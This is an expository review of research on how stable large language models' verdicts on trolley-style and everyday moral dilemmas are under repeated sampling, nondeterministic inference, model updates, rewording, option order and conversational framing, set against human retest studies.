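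Low agreement doesn't always mean contradictory advice. On the footbridge dilemma, two replies from o1-mini took opposite sides only 16% of the time. Most mismatches involved a refusal or an evasive reply. Pfeffer and colleagues attribute the refusals to restrictions on violent content. Himmelreich found 28 replies in their data in which o1-mini mistook the dilemma for a real crisis and recommended mental health services.

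If only clear verdicts count, agreement between two runs rises to 56% for o1-mini on the footbridge dilemma and 51% for GPT-4o on the switch dilemma. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Yet o1-mini's clear verdicts favored the push by two to one, so a model can favor one answer overall and still often give a different one when asked again.

High agreement can reflect repeated refusals rather than a steady verdict. When Himmelreich sent the footbridge prompt to o3-mini 1,000 times, the model refused 88.5% of the requests. Two runs agreed 79% of the time, almost always because both were refusals.

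The result also depends on how researchers sort the replies. Many of the GPT-4o replies to the switch dilemma that Himmelreich collected began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma. Himmelreich counted these as unclear answers, as Pfeffer and colleagues had done, which gives a two-run agreement of 28%. Counting them as refusals would raise it to 33%.

With 1,000 requests, the sampling error on a figure such as 41.5% is only about three percentage points either way, but that margin covers only chance variation in replies to the same prompt. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single wording for each dilemma, so the table shows only how reliably the models answered those two prompts.

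### Five newer models, three runs each

Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Their verdicts varied across the three runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and whether its reasoning was on or off (Gemini's was set to its minimum instead of off).

If a model says "yes" to a scenario with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise, three runs are not unanimous with probability $3p(1-p)$, and two runs differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The flip rate between two runs is therefore two thirds of the share of scenarios that varied across three. If 7 in 100 scenarios varied across three runs, the flip rate is just under 5%, so two runs agree about 95% of the time on average.

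This is a large improvement on GPT-4o's 33%, but the tests differ. Madur's prompt demanded a binary judgment, and only 15 of the 100 scenarios were trolley problems or similar cases. Many of the others were easy, at least for models. With reasoning off, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios.

Three runs give a fair estimate of the average over 100 scenarios but provide little information about any single scenario. A model that gives the minority verdict 10% of the time will still produce three identical answers 73% of the time, and one that is evenly split will do so 25% of the time. A researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a 10% minority verdict at least once. Madur treats the three runs as a check on noise in individual calls, not as a study of sampling variation, and estimates that ten runs would have cost roughly $100.

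Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be chance, since Madur didn't compare two sets of three runs in the same mode. In a bad case, the verdicts on all seven scenarios that varied would be coin tosses, as would those on about two more scenarios that came out unanimous by luck. The majority verdict would then differ between two sets of runs on four or five scenarios, even if both sets used the same mode.

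That estimate allows for a real effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, but both ran at temperature 0. At that setting, a nearly tied scenario can produce the same verdict three times in each mode and still flip between modes, because any small change to the calculation can change the verdict. The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also hard to interpret. The model averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning per call, against 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so reasoning had little opportunity to change its verdict.

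Two chatbots can each give the same verdict every time and still disagree with each other. With reasoning off, all five models permitted pulling the lever, but only Gemini 3 Flash also endorsed pushing the stranger. Madur measures agreement between models with Cohen's kappa and finds about 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

Madur's runs do not show whether verdicts stay the same over weeks. Huang re-sent thousands of identical prompts about moral dilemmas after a delay, at temperature 1 and with reasoning off. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days.

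Luna's lower figure probably reflects random sampling rather than a gradual change in the model. Its answers agreed no more often when collected about 3 days apart (82.5%) than about 14 days apart (85.7%), and its average leaning across the dilemmas barely moved. The figures exclude pairs in which Huang's software couldn't extract both answers, about a fifth of the pairs for Haiku and Luna and a quarter for Sonnet. Sonnet's near-perfect score is also less impressive because a fixed bias, such as its bias toward answering "no", tends to produce the same answer each time.

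### People asked twice

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people rate the sacrifice in each of six dilemmas twice, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The average correlation between the first and second ratings across the dilemmas was 0.66. Of the ratings, 49% changed by at least a point, including the 14% that crossed the midpoint.

People's reliability also varied by dilemma. The share of participants who changed sides ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas, and was 10% on the footbridge dilemma. The study did not include the switch dilemma, so it provides no human benchmark for the dilemma on which GPT-4o's answers were so divided.

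Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66. Its participants gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas, and some of them answered again at least eight days later. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings for each dilemma and then averaged the results. Chance changes on individual dilemmas partly cancel in a person's average, so averages, including scores from dilemma batteries, usually correlate more strongly than single answers. On the other hand, yes-or-no answers lose information about how strongly people hold a view. Both studies found that people are moderately stable.

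If people had changed sides because they thought of a better argument, the 14% would not count against them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting participants back for a third round about a week after the second, and 241 gave usable answers. Changes made for a reason should last, but people who had changed their judgment between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Questionnaires on open-minded thinking didn't predict who changed. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking or talking about them, and they accounted for fewer than a fifth of the changes.

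All of this evidence suggests that most of the changes are arbitrary, but it isn't conclusive. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and reasons could explain some lasting changes while noise explains the rest. If most of the changes are arbitrary, human inconsistency in these dilemmas is largely the same kind of fault as a chatbot's.

GPT-5.6 Luna's flip rate in Huang's retest is almost exactly 14%, close to the human rate. But the two figures come from very different tests, so they don't show that the chatbot is as reliable as a person.

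Unlike a model in a fresh conversation, people can remember their first answer and repeat it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to limit this by changing the characters' names between rounds, but many participants must have recognized a story about pushing someone off a bridge. If people could forget their first answer, they might well change sides more often than 14% of the time.

Besides the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint of the scale, another 11% moved onto or off it. On a yes-or-no question, people at the midpoint would have had to pick a side, and some would have picked differently each time. The human flip rate is therefore probably above 14% on yes-or-no questions, the kind researchers put to chatbots.

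The hardest problem is deciding what counts as one respondent. The human figures come from hundreds of people who each answered twice, while the figures for GPT-4o come from one model that answered 1,000 times. A chatbot that gives advice should be compared with one person answering twice, since a user who returns to it expects the same adviser, not another member of the public. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 90% of participants did not cross the midpoint of the scale when they judged the footbridge dilemma a second time. Pfeffer and colleagues note that GPT-4o's spread of answers to the switch dilemma resembles the results of human surveys, which might suggest treating each run as a different person. But a model could then change its answer often and still look normal, because people often disagree with each other. In the survey by Awad and colleagues, 51% endorsed the push on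 average, so two people picked at random would agree about half the time.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the scores can still change slightly between requests, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

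A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this as the main cause. Its researchers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got results that were identical to the last digit.

They blame batching instead. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together. How the software divides up the additions depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users have no control over which batch their request joins. The number of other users can affect the rounding, although their words don't enter the reply.

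According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences are tiny and change the output only when the top two scores are almost equal. A model that answers "yes" or "no" at once is therefore affected only on dilemmas where the two answers score almost equally. A model that reasons first is more likely to be affected, because a near tie could occur at any token of its reasoning.

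*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect by varying the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size while always taking the top-scoring token. With a common 16-bit number format, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across 12 setups. With a more precise 32-bit format, the variation almost vanished. Although this result comes from mathematics problems, the rounding works the same way when a model answers a moral dilemma.

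Engineers can remove this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that fixes the order of the additions and gives the same output regardless of the batch. This makes experiments repeatable, but a model that was nearly tied between two verdicts is still nearly tied. Caching is more misleading. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that some services store a reply and return it whenever the same request comes in again, so a researcher could record 1,000 identical verdicts when the model had produced only one.

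### When the respondent changes

A retest measures reliability only if the same model answers both times. Someone who asked ChatGPT about the switch dilemma before and after a move from GPT-4o to o1-mini would have seen "yes" answers rise from about 42% to 99%, but that reflects a difference between the two models, not instability in either one. The distinction may not matter to users, since, as Pfeffer and colleagues point out, people trust the ChatGPT brand rather than a particular version, but it matters a great deal to researchers because a retest across an update mixes each model's unreliability with the difference between the models.

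Researchers can't always repeat a test on the same model. OpenAI has since retired o1-mini, so nobody can check its 1,000 answers to the footbridge dilemma. Himmelreich had to use its closest successor, o3-mini, which refused that prompt 88.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for o1-mini.

Researchers try to avoid this problem by requesting a dated version of a model instead of using a general name such as "gpt-4o", which the developer can redirect to a newer version. But even a dated version's behavior can change. Himmelreich sent the switch prompt to the same version of GPT-4o that Pfeffer and colleagues had used, with the same settings, and then sent it again nine days later.

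| Test of GPT-4o on the switch dilemma | Requests | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused | Two-run agreement | "Yes" among clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 1,000 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 33% | 57% |
| Himmelreich, March 5, 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3% | 20.7% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 28% | 59% |
| Himmelreich, March 14, 2026 | 100 | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% | 32% | 45% |

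The fall in "yes" answers from 41.5% to 30.3% and then to 14% is far too large to be due to chance. The share stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the March 5 session, so the fall didn't happen gradually during testing. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or some other part of the service around the model.

The last column supports that suspicion. Among replies that gave a clear verdict, the share of "yes" hardly differed between the first two tests. The 45% in the third comes from only 31 replies, too few to show a real change. The main change was in how often GPT-4o gave a clear verdict.

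Two-run agreement within each date is nearly the same in all three rows, so a researcher could detect the drift only by comparing answers across dates. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it returns a code with each reply, called a system fingerprint, that identifies the setup behind it. Himmelreich did not record these codes and so could not confirm the cause of the drift.

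Huang found a similar change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model. Between June and August 2026, the effect of the order of the answer options fell by roughly half, while the effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began refusing two veterinary dilemmas it had previously answered. The estimate for the order effect rests on only 11 groups of matched prompts, so its size is uncertain, but larger comparisons pointed in the same direction.

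The prompt can change without the researcher noticing. Huang intercepted what popular command-line tools send to the models and found that, by default, Anthropic's tool added 17,766 characters of instructions about software engineering to each moral dilemma. A researcher who switches tools, or whose tool updates itself, is no longer sending the identical question.

The respondent in a retest is therefore the whole system that produces the reply: the model, its settings, any hidden instructions and the service that runs it. To learn how much one system varies, a researcher should send the repeats close together, before it has time to change. A researcher who wants to know how consistent the advice is for someone who comes back a month later should space the repeats weeks apart and count the effects of updates as part of the result. Huang recommends re-sending some of the old prompts before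 combining answers from different dates, to see how far the system has drifted.

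## Rewording the dilemma or the answer options

Users who describe the switch dilemma to a chatbot choose the wording, point of view and question format, usually without much thought. Researchers vary each of these separately because even a consistent respondent would react differently to different changes.

Rewording the story from "a runaway trolley is heading for five workers" to "five workers are standing in the path of a trolley that nobody can stop" should not change the chatbot's verdict. Changing the point of view, for example from "I am standing next to the lever" to "Sam is standing next to the lever", should not change it either, as long as the new version implies no new facts.

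A respondent's verdict should stay the same when the question is reversed or the options are reordered or relabeled, even though the word or label that expresses it changes. Someone who says "yes" to "Is it permissible to pull the lever?" should say "no" to "Is it wrong to pull the lever?" If "(A) pull the lever, (B) do nothing" becomes "(A) do nothing, (B) pull the lever", a respondent who chose A should now choose B. If only the labels change, say from A and B to 1 and 2, the respondent should pick the same action under its new label.

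A model that always replies "(A)" looks perfectly consistent until someone swaps the options. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) uses "position bias" for a preference based on where an option appears and "selection bias" for a preference for a label such as "A".

### Early tests of question wording

In 2023, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models. About half were easy ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?") and the rest were hard ("Should I tell a white lie?"). Each scenario came in six forms, made from three question templates and two orders of the options. If $p_z$ is the distribution of a model's choices under form $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all forms $Z$, their measure of consistency is

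$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With two options and base-2 logarithms, a model scores 1 if it always picks the same action and 0 if it always picks whichever option comes first. A model that chooses at random with equal probability also scores 1, because the wording doesn't affect its choice probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues also reported the average entropy of the choices within each form.

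Most models chose the commonsense action in the easy scenarios, but some were uncertain even there. The two measures showed that some of these uncertain models gave different answers to different forms of the question, while others were uncertain whichever form the researchers used.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, used a variant of the switch dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. In a test of two Llama 3 models, at least four of five paraphrases produced the same choice in 75.9% of cases (κ = 0.56). Random choices would agree that often in 37.5% of cases, so the models were responding to more than the wording. The paraphrases still split three to two in about a quarter of cases, assuming every answer named one of the two groups.

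Jin and colleagues also noticed that models were biased toward the word "swerving" over "keeping going", so they removed both terms and listed the two groups in both orders.

### Surface edits and changes in point of view

The most detailed study of rewording concerns everyday quarrels, not sacrificial dilemmas. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, because caffeine makes his girlfriend anxious, the narrator had questioned her decision to drink tea.

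Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault in the originals and the rewrites. They could also decline to give a verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, and both found that all 100 kept the core conflict.

The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. The point-of-view changes put the post either in the third person, about "the main person", or in the first person without the forum's jargon. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the majority verdict across three runs on the original post.

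| Model | Flipped by surface edits | Flipped by point-of-view changes | Varied across three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits flip verdicts at a rate within the noise floor, which they put at 4% to 13% depending on the model. This is true on average, but GPT-4.1's flip rate under surface edits was almost twice its noise floor.

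The noise floor is also too high for this comparison. It counts every post on which any of three runs disagreed, whereas a flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of three. If a post has only two plausible verdicts, resampling alone would produce flip rates between a third and two thirds of the figures in the last column, or about 3% to 6% on average. Surface edits therefore probably did change a few verdicts in 100.

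The point-of-view changes flipped verdicts at rates well above either version of the noise floor, 27.3% for the third-person rewrite and 21.3% for the first-person rewrite. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite kept the narrator and mainly removed the signs that the text was a post on a particular forum. Much of the effect may therefore come from the loss of the forum setting rather than a change of narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tailored the evaluation prompts to each format, which may account for some of the flips.

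Changing the narrator can also justify a different verdict. People who describe their own quarrels want to look reasonable, and a careful reader allows for this. A third-person account presents the same claims as established fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly change how much agency or intent the text implies, which can matter morally.

The switch dilemma leaves less room for such differences because it stipulates the facts. Even so, "Should I pull the lever?" might come from someone in a real emergency, while "Should Sam pull the lever?" reads like a classroom exercise. o1-mini sometimes read the footbridge dilemma as a real emergency. The 24.3% figure is not an estimate for trolley problems because it comes from disputes in which the narrator's honesty is part of the question.

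Two other findings are more likely to apply to sacrificial dilemmas. Rewording flipped a model's verdict most often on the posts where that verdict also varied under resampling. Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for verdicts that blamed everyone. Rewording seems mostly to change verdicts that were already close. If so, GPT-4o's verdict on the switch dilemma, which was already nearly a coin toss, should be especially easy to change.

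A third set of edits added a line meant to sway the model and flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Models blamed the narrator more often when the added line was "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and also when narrators defended themselves with a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here". These edits are not paraphrases, and other people's opinions of a quarrel are weak evidence about it, so some of the flips may be reasonable.

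### Changing the instructions but not the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions that came with the posts. One version asked for the verdict and then an explanation, another asked for the explanation first, and a third put the instructions in the system message, which a chatbot's operator normally writes. On average, any two formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time (κ = 0.55).

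When the models received a post with no instructions, they mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model sorted these free-form replies into the same categories and classified 9.2% of them as blaming the narrator alone, whereas the share was 38.2% when the instructions asked for a verdict first. Chatbots may therefore respond much more mildly in ordinary use than in researchers' tests.

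Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested format changes and story changes on different mixes of posts, so their results do not establish their conclusion that the format matters more than any change to the story. The format test used 1,200 texts, with equal numbers of each of four verdicts. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party, and these are the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained a larger share of close calls, which flip easily under any change.

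The format clearly has some effect, since verdicts on unedited posts differed between pairs of the three formats 22.5% to 28.0% of the time, far more than resampling alone would explain. Part of this effect may be useful, because a model that writes its explanation first can use it to reach a better verdict. Moving the same instructions to the system message offers no such benefit, but it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

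### The order and labels of the options

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) asked several models to choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Most of the models seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving people over pets. When Oh and Demberg repeated the study, they found a flaw in how the software generated the scenarios. When the two groups differed in size, "Case 1" spared the larger one about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to prefer saving more lives. It would also appear to prefer pets to people, since "Case 1" usually spared the pets.

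Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios and put them to four models in 16 versions of the prompt. The first five rows of the table give the share of choices that changed from the original version.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| Labels swapped, descriptions left in place | 65.0% | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
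| Descriptions swapped, labels left in place | 51.7% | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |
| Two vertical bars between the parts of the prompt | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Instruction phrased as a question | 69.0% | 8.8% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| *Same choice in all 16 versions* | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Random guessing would change half of the choices. A higher rate, such as Mistral 7B's 78.2%, means that the model was responding to something other than the content. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a particular label, but a preference for a position fits the figures better. When they swapped the labels but left the descriptions in the same order, Mistral 7B kept its choice 90% of the time, so its choices changed mostly when the descriptions moved.

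The researchers sampled answers at temperature 0.6 but did not report a noise floor, the share of choices that change when the same prompt is repeated. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B suggest that its noise floor might be about 11%. Four trivial edits (two kinds of separator, the question form and an instruction never to begin with "I") each changed between 10.9% and 11.7% of its choices. We would expect such similar results if the edits had no effect and about 11% of the choices would have changed anyway. Changing the order or labels of the options changed roughly two to three times as many choices, so those edits probably did influence the model.

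Requiring the same choice in all 16 versions is also a harsh test for a model that answers with some randomness. If a model gave its less common answer 6% of the time in every version, its answers to any two versions would differ about 11% of the time, but all 16 would match in only 37% of scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B's answers all matched in 12.6% of scenarios, which is still well below 37%.

Oh and Demberg infer that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The data give no sign of this capability in the small models, whose choices mostly followed the labels and positions of the answer options. But the inference is too strong for Llama 3.1 70B, which fairly consistently chose to save more lives and to save people over pets. Takemoto had reported the clearest agreement with people on these two preferences. The model's preferences were inconsistent on things like gender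 and fitness, on which a respondent might reasonably have no view.

### Questions that reverse "yes" and "no"

Yes-or-no questions have the same problem, because a model may favor the word "no" regardless of the verdict it expresses. (Huang points out that the order of the two words in the prompt can matter too.) *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people to see whether both are affected.

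In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They asked the models either to give advice or to answer as if they were participants. When a dilemma set a better overall result against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. Psychologists call a preference for harm through inaction over equal harm through action "omission bias".

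In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "no" mean the opposite decision, whereas people did not. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the pattern held across prompting methods and types of dilemma. In the switch dilemma, such a model would lean toward "no" whether it was asked about pulling the lever or about leaving it alone, much as GPT-4o-mini leaned toward "yes" in Himmelreich's test.

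Answering "no" to two opposite questions can be consistent. Someone who is neutral about pulling the lever can truthfully say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it. Similarly, someone who thinks pulling the lever is optional can answer "no" both when asked whether they should pull it and when asked whether they should refrain.

| View of pulling the lever | "You should pull it" | "You should not pull it" | "Pulling it is permissible" | "Pulling it is wrong" |
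|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Optional | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Forbidden | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

The last two columns are opposites in every row, so "permissible" and "wrong" make a strict test of polarity. "Should" and "should not" make one only if the respondent does not regard the act as optional. Forcing a choice between "approve" and "oppose" also makes the two answers opposites, but it requires a neutral respondent to pick a side.

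Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used the less strict pair. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. Each model had to agree or disagree with either the proposal that he should rob the store or the proposal that he should not. They collected 30 answers to each wording and counted disagreement with the negative proposal as acceptance of the act.

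By this count, four small open-weight models accepted the proposed act 24% of the time with the positive wording and 77% of the time with the negative one. They disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals under both wordings. For eight US commercial models, acceptance rose only from 25% to 34%. For four Chinese models, it fell from 37% to 21%.

Changes on some individual dilemmas were much larger than these averages. The US models' acceptance of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%. In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Acceptance of firing rose from 50% to 88% among the US models and fell from 48% to 25% among the Chinese ones.

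The models might have regarded the acts as optional, which would make disagreeing with both proposals coherent. Elkins and Chun reject this explanation because human coders read 198 of the responses and found only one that called the act permissible but not required. This evidence is good but not decisive, since the models were not prompted to mention a middle position.

A more serious problem is that the prompt never explained what the models were agreeing or disagreeing with. An answer of "disagree" to the proposal that the man should not rob the store may have meant disagreement with robbing the store. The coders' results suggest this happened often. Of 102 coded responses that counted as accepting the act, 39 did not support it, including 25 that argued against it. After Elkins and Chun adjusted for the coding, support for the acts was 34% with the positive wording and 26% with the negative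 wording.

Most of the reversal in the raw figures therefore seems to lie in the answer word, while the reasons changed much less. A user who reads the whole reply sees these more stable reasons, but a researcher whose software records only "agree" or "disagree" does not. The user may also find that the reasons contradict the answer, as they did in 13% of the coded responses. The rate was 32% for the small models and under 5% for both commercial groups.

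### Reversing what happens if nobody acts

Another kind of rewording keeps both outcomes but changes which one follows from doing nothing. In the usual switch dilemma, five people die unless you pull the lever. In a reversed version, a friend will pull it unless you intervene. Someone who answers "no" to both "Will you pull the lever?" and "Will you stop your friend?" lets five people die in the first case and one in the second.

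In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 such pairs from the hard scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely either waits for the driver's word or is about to go ahead. The table covers eight of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
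|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would say "yes" to both questions about as often as "no" to both. Grok 4.3 comes close to that balance, so its inconsistent pairs could be random variation on close decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions 39 times and "yes" to both only once, which chance cannot explain.

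The rates would be lower on a broader set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios that divided a panel of five simulated philosophers. Each philosopher was the same model instructed to follow a different moral theory. Across the first eight models tested, the average rate of double "no" answers was 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on scenarios drawn at random from the whole pool.

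Lee and colleagues interpret answering "no" to both of their questions as omission bias. But "no" means doing nothing in both questions, so a model with a fixed preference for the word would get the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result may reflect only the bias toward "no" that Huang found in that model. To separate the two biases, researchers would also have to ask "Will you leave the lever alone?", where "yes" means doing nothing.

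The two versions may also differ morally. A person can believe it would be wrong to kill someone by pulling the lever without believing they must stop a friend from doing it, especially when stopping the friend would leave five people to die. On that view, it matters morally who acts, and the reversed version changes who acts. Answering "no" to both versions is therefore a contradiction only for a respondent who judges by outcomes alone.

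Lee and colleagues tried four ways of making the first eight models more consistent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut double "no" answers from 30% to 14% but raised double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%, so the share of consistent pairs grew only from 64% to 72%. Asking the models to state a moral principle first had a similar but smaller effect.

The other two methods increased double "no" answers, to 40% when the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 57% when they had to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma. In both methods, the model wrote down a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that it then rationalized that answer, which would also explain why reasoning helped when it came before any answer.

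### Which changes still affect recent models

Rewording the story has the least effect. The five models from 2026 that Madur tested each gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of ten paraphrased pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect, since a model that changed its verdict on 10% of paraphrases would still match on at least nine pairs about 74% of the time. But the result agrees with the low flip rates that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for surface edits in older models.

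Negation still affects some recent models and not others. If a model is consistent and never treats an act as optional, its rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" add up to 100%. Elkins and Chun found average totals within one percentage point of that for GLM-4.6 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, and six points away for GPT-5.1. Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so the researchers also measured the largest swing in acceptance across four wordings, two of which changed more than the polarity. The average swing was 18 points for GPT-5.1 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning seems to help, since Grok 4.1's average swing was 47 points without it and 20 with it.

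The order of the options can also matter, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Huang's tests. Reversing the default outcome produced a clear lean toward "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek Chat, which could be due to either the word itself or the inaction.

The evidence on point of view and instructions is older and comes from everyday disputes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models of that generation, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that they also changed their verdicts, with an overall flip rate of 19.4% in a sample of 1,200 texts. It is still unclear how far a change of narrator would move a current model's verdict on the switch or footbridge dilemma.

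## Changing the conversation around the dilemma

The model computes its verdict from the whole conversation, so a user can change the prompt without changing the dilemma's wording. Earlier turns add the model's own replies and the user's other messages, with their facts, arguments and opinions. Researchers can copy, edit or invent the model's replies because they are only text. For example, the prompt template in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the model's first analysis, followed by a persuasive challenge and a request for an updated judgment.

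A new fact can justify a change of verdict in a way that small talk cannot. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, also treat the order of a user's arguments as irrelevant, since order does not affect which argument is stronger. To tell whether a chatbot is responding to reasons or to irrelevant features, researchers have to vary one feature of the conversation at a time.

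### Four models in 48,000 conversations

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 200 dilemmas from an existing collection. Half were everyday problems, such as whether to buy cheap goods made in sweatshops for a charity event, and half were riskier choices that an AI agent might face. Each came with one argument for a proposed action and one against. A script played the user, presented both arguments, and then asked, "So what do I do?"

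The script varied the order of the arguments and whether they came in one message or two. The user supported the action, opposed it or gave no view. The user could also add small talk or a new fact relevant to the choice, each in normal type or in capitals, or add nothing. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 versions of each dilemma, or 48,000 conversations across Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every reply from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a check on 50 questions per model, its scores exactly matched human ratings 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

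Reversing the order of the arguments flipped the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the arguments over two messages flipped it in 10% to 24%. Declaring a view moved the judgments of three models toward it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a two-point scale, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. The paper's figure of up to 6.5% is the largest of these shifts as a share of the scale, not of verdicts. Small talk changed the average judgment by less than 0.03 points in every model, and capital letters made no difference.

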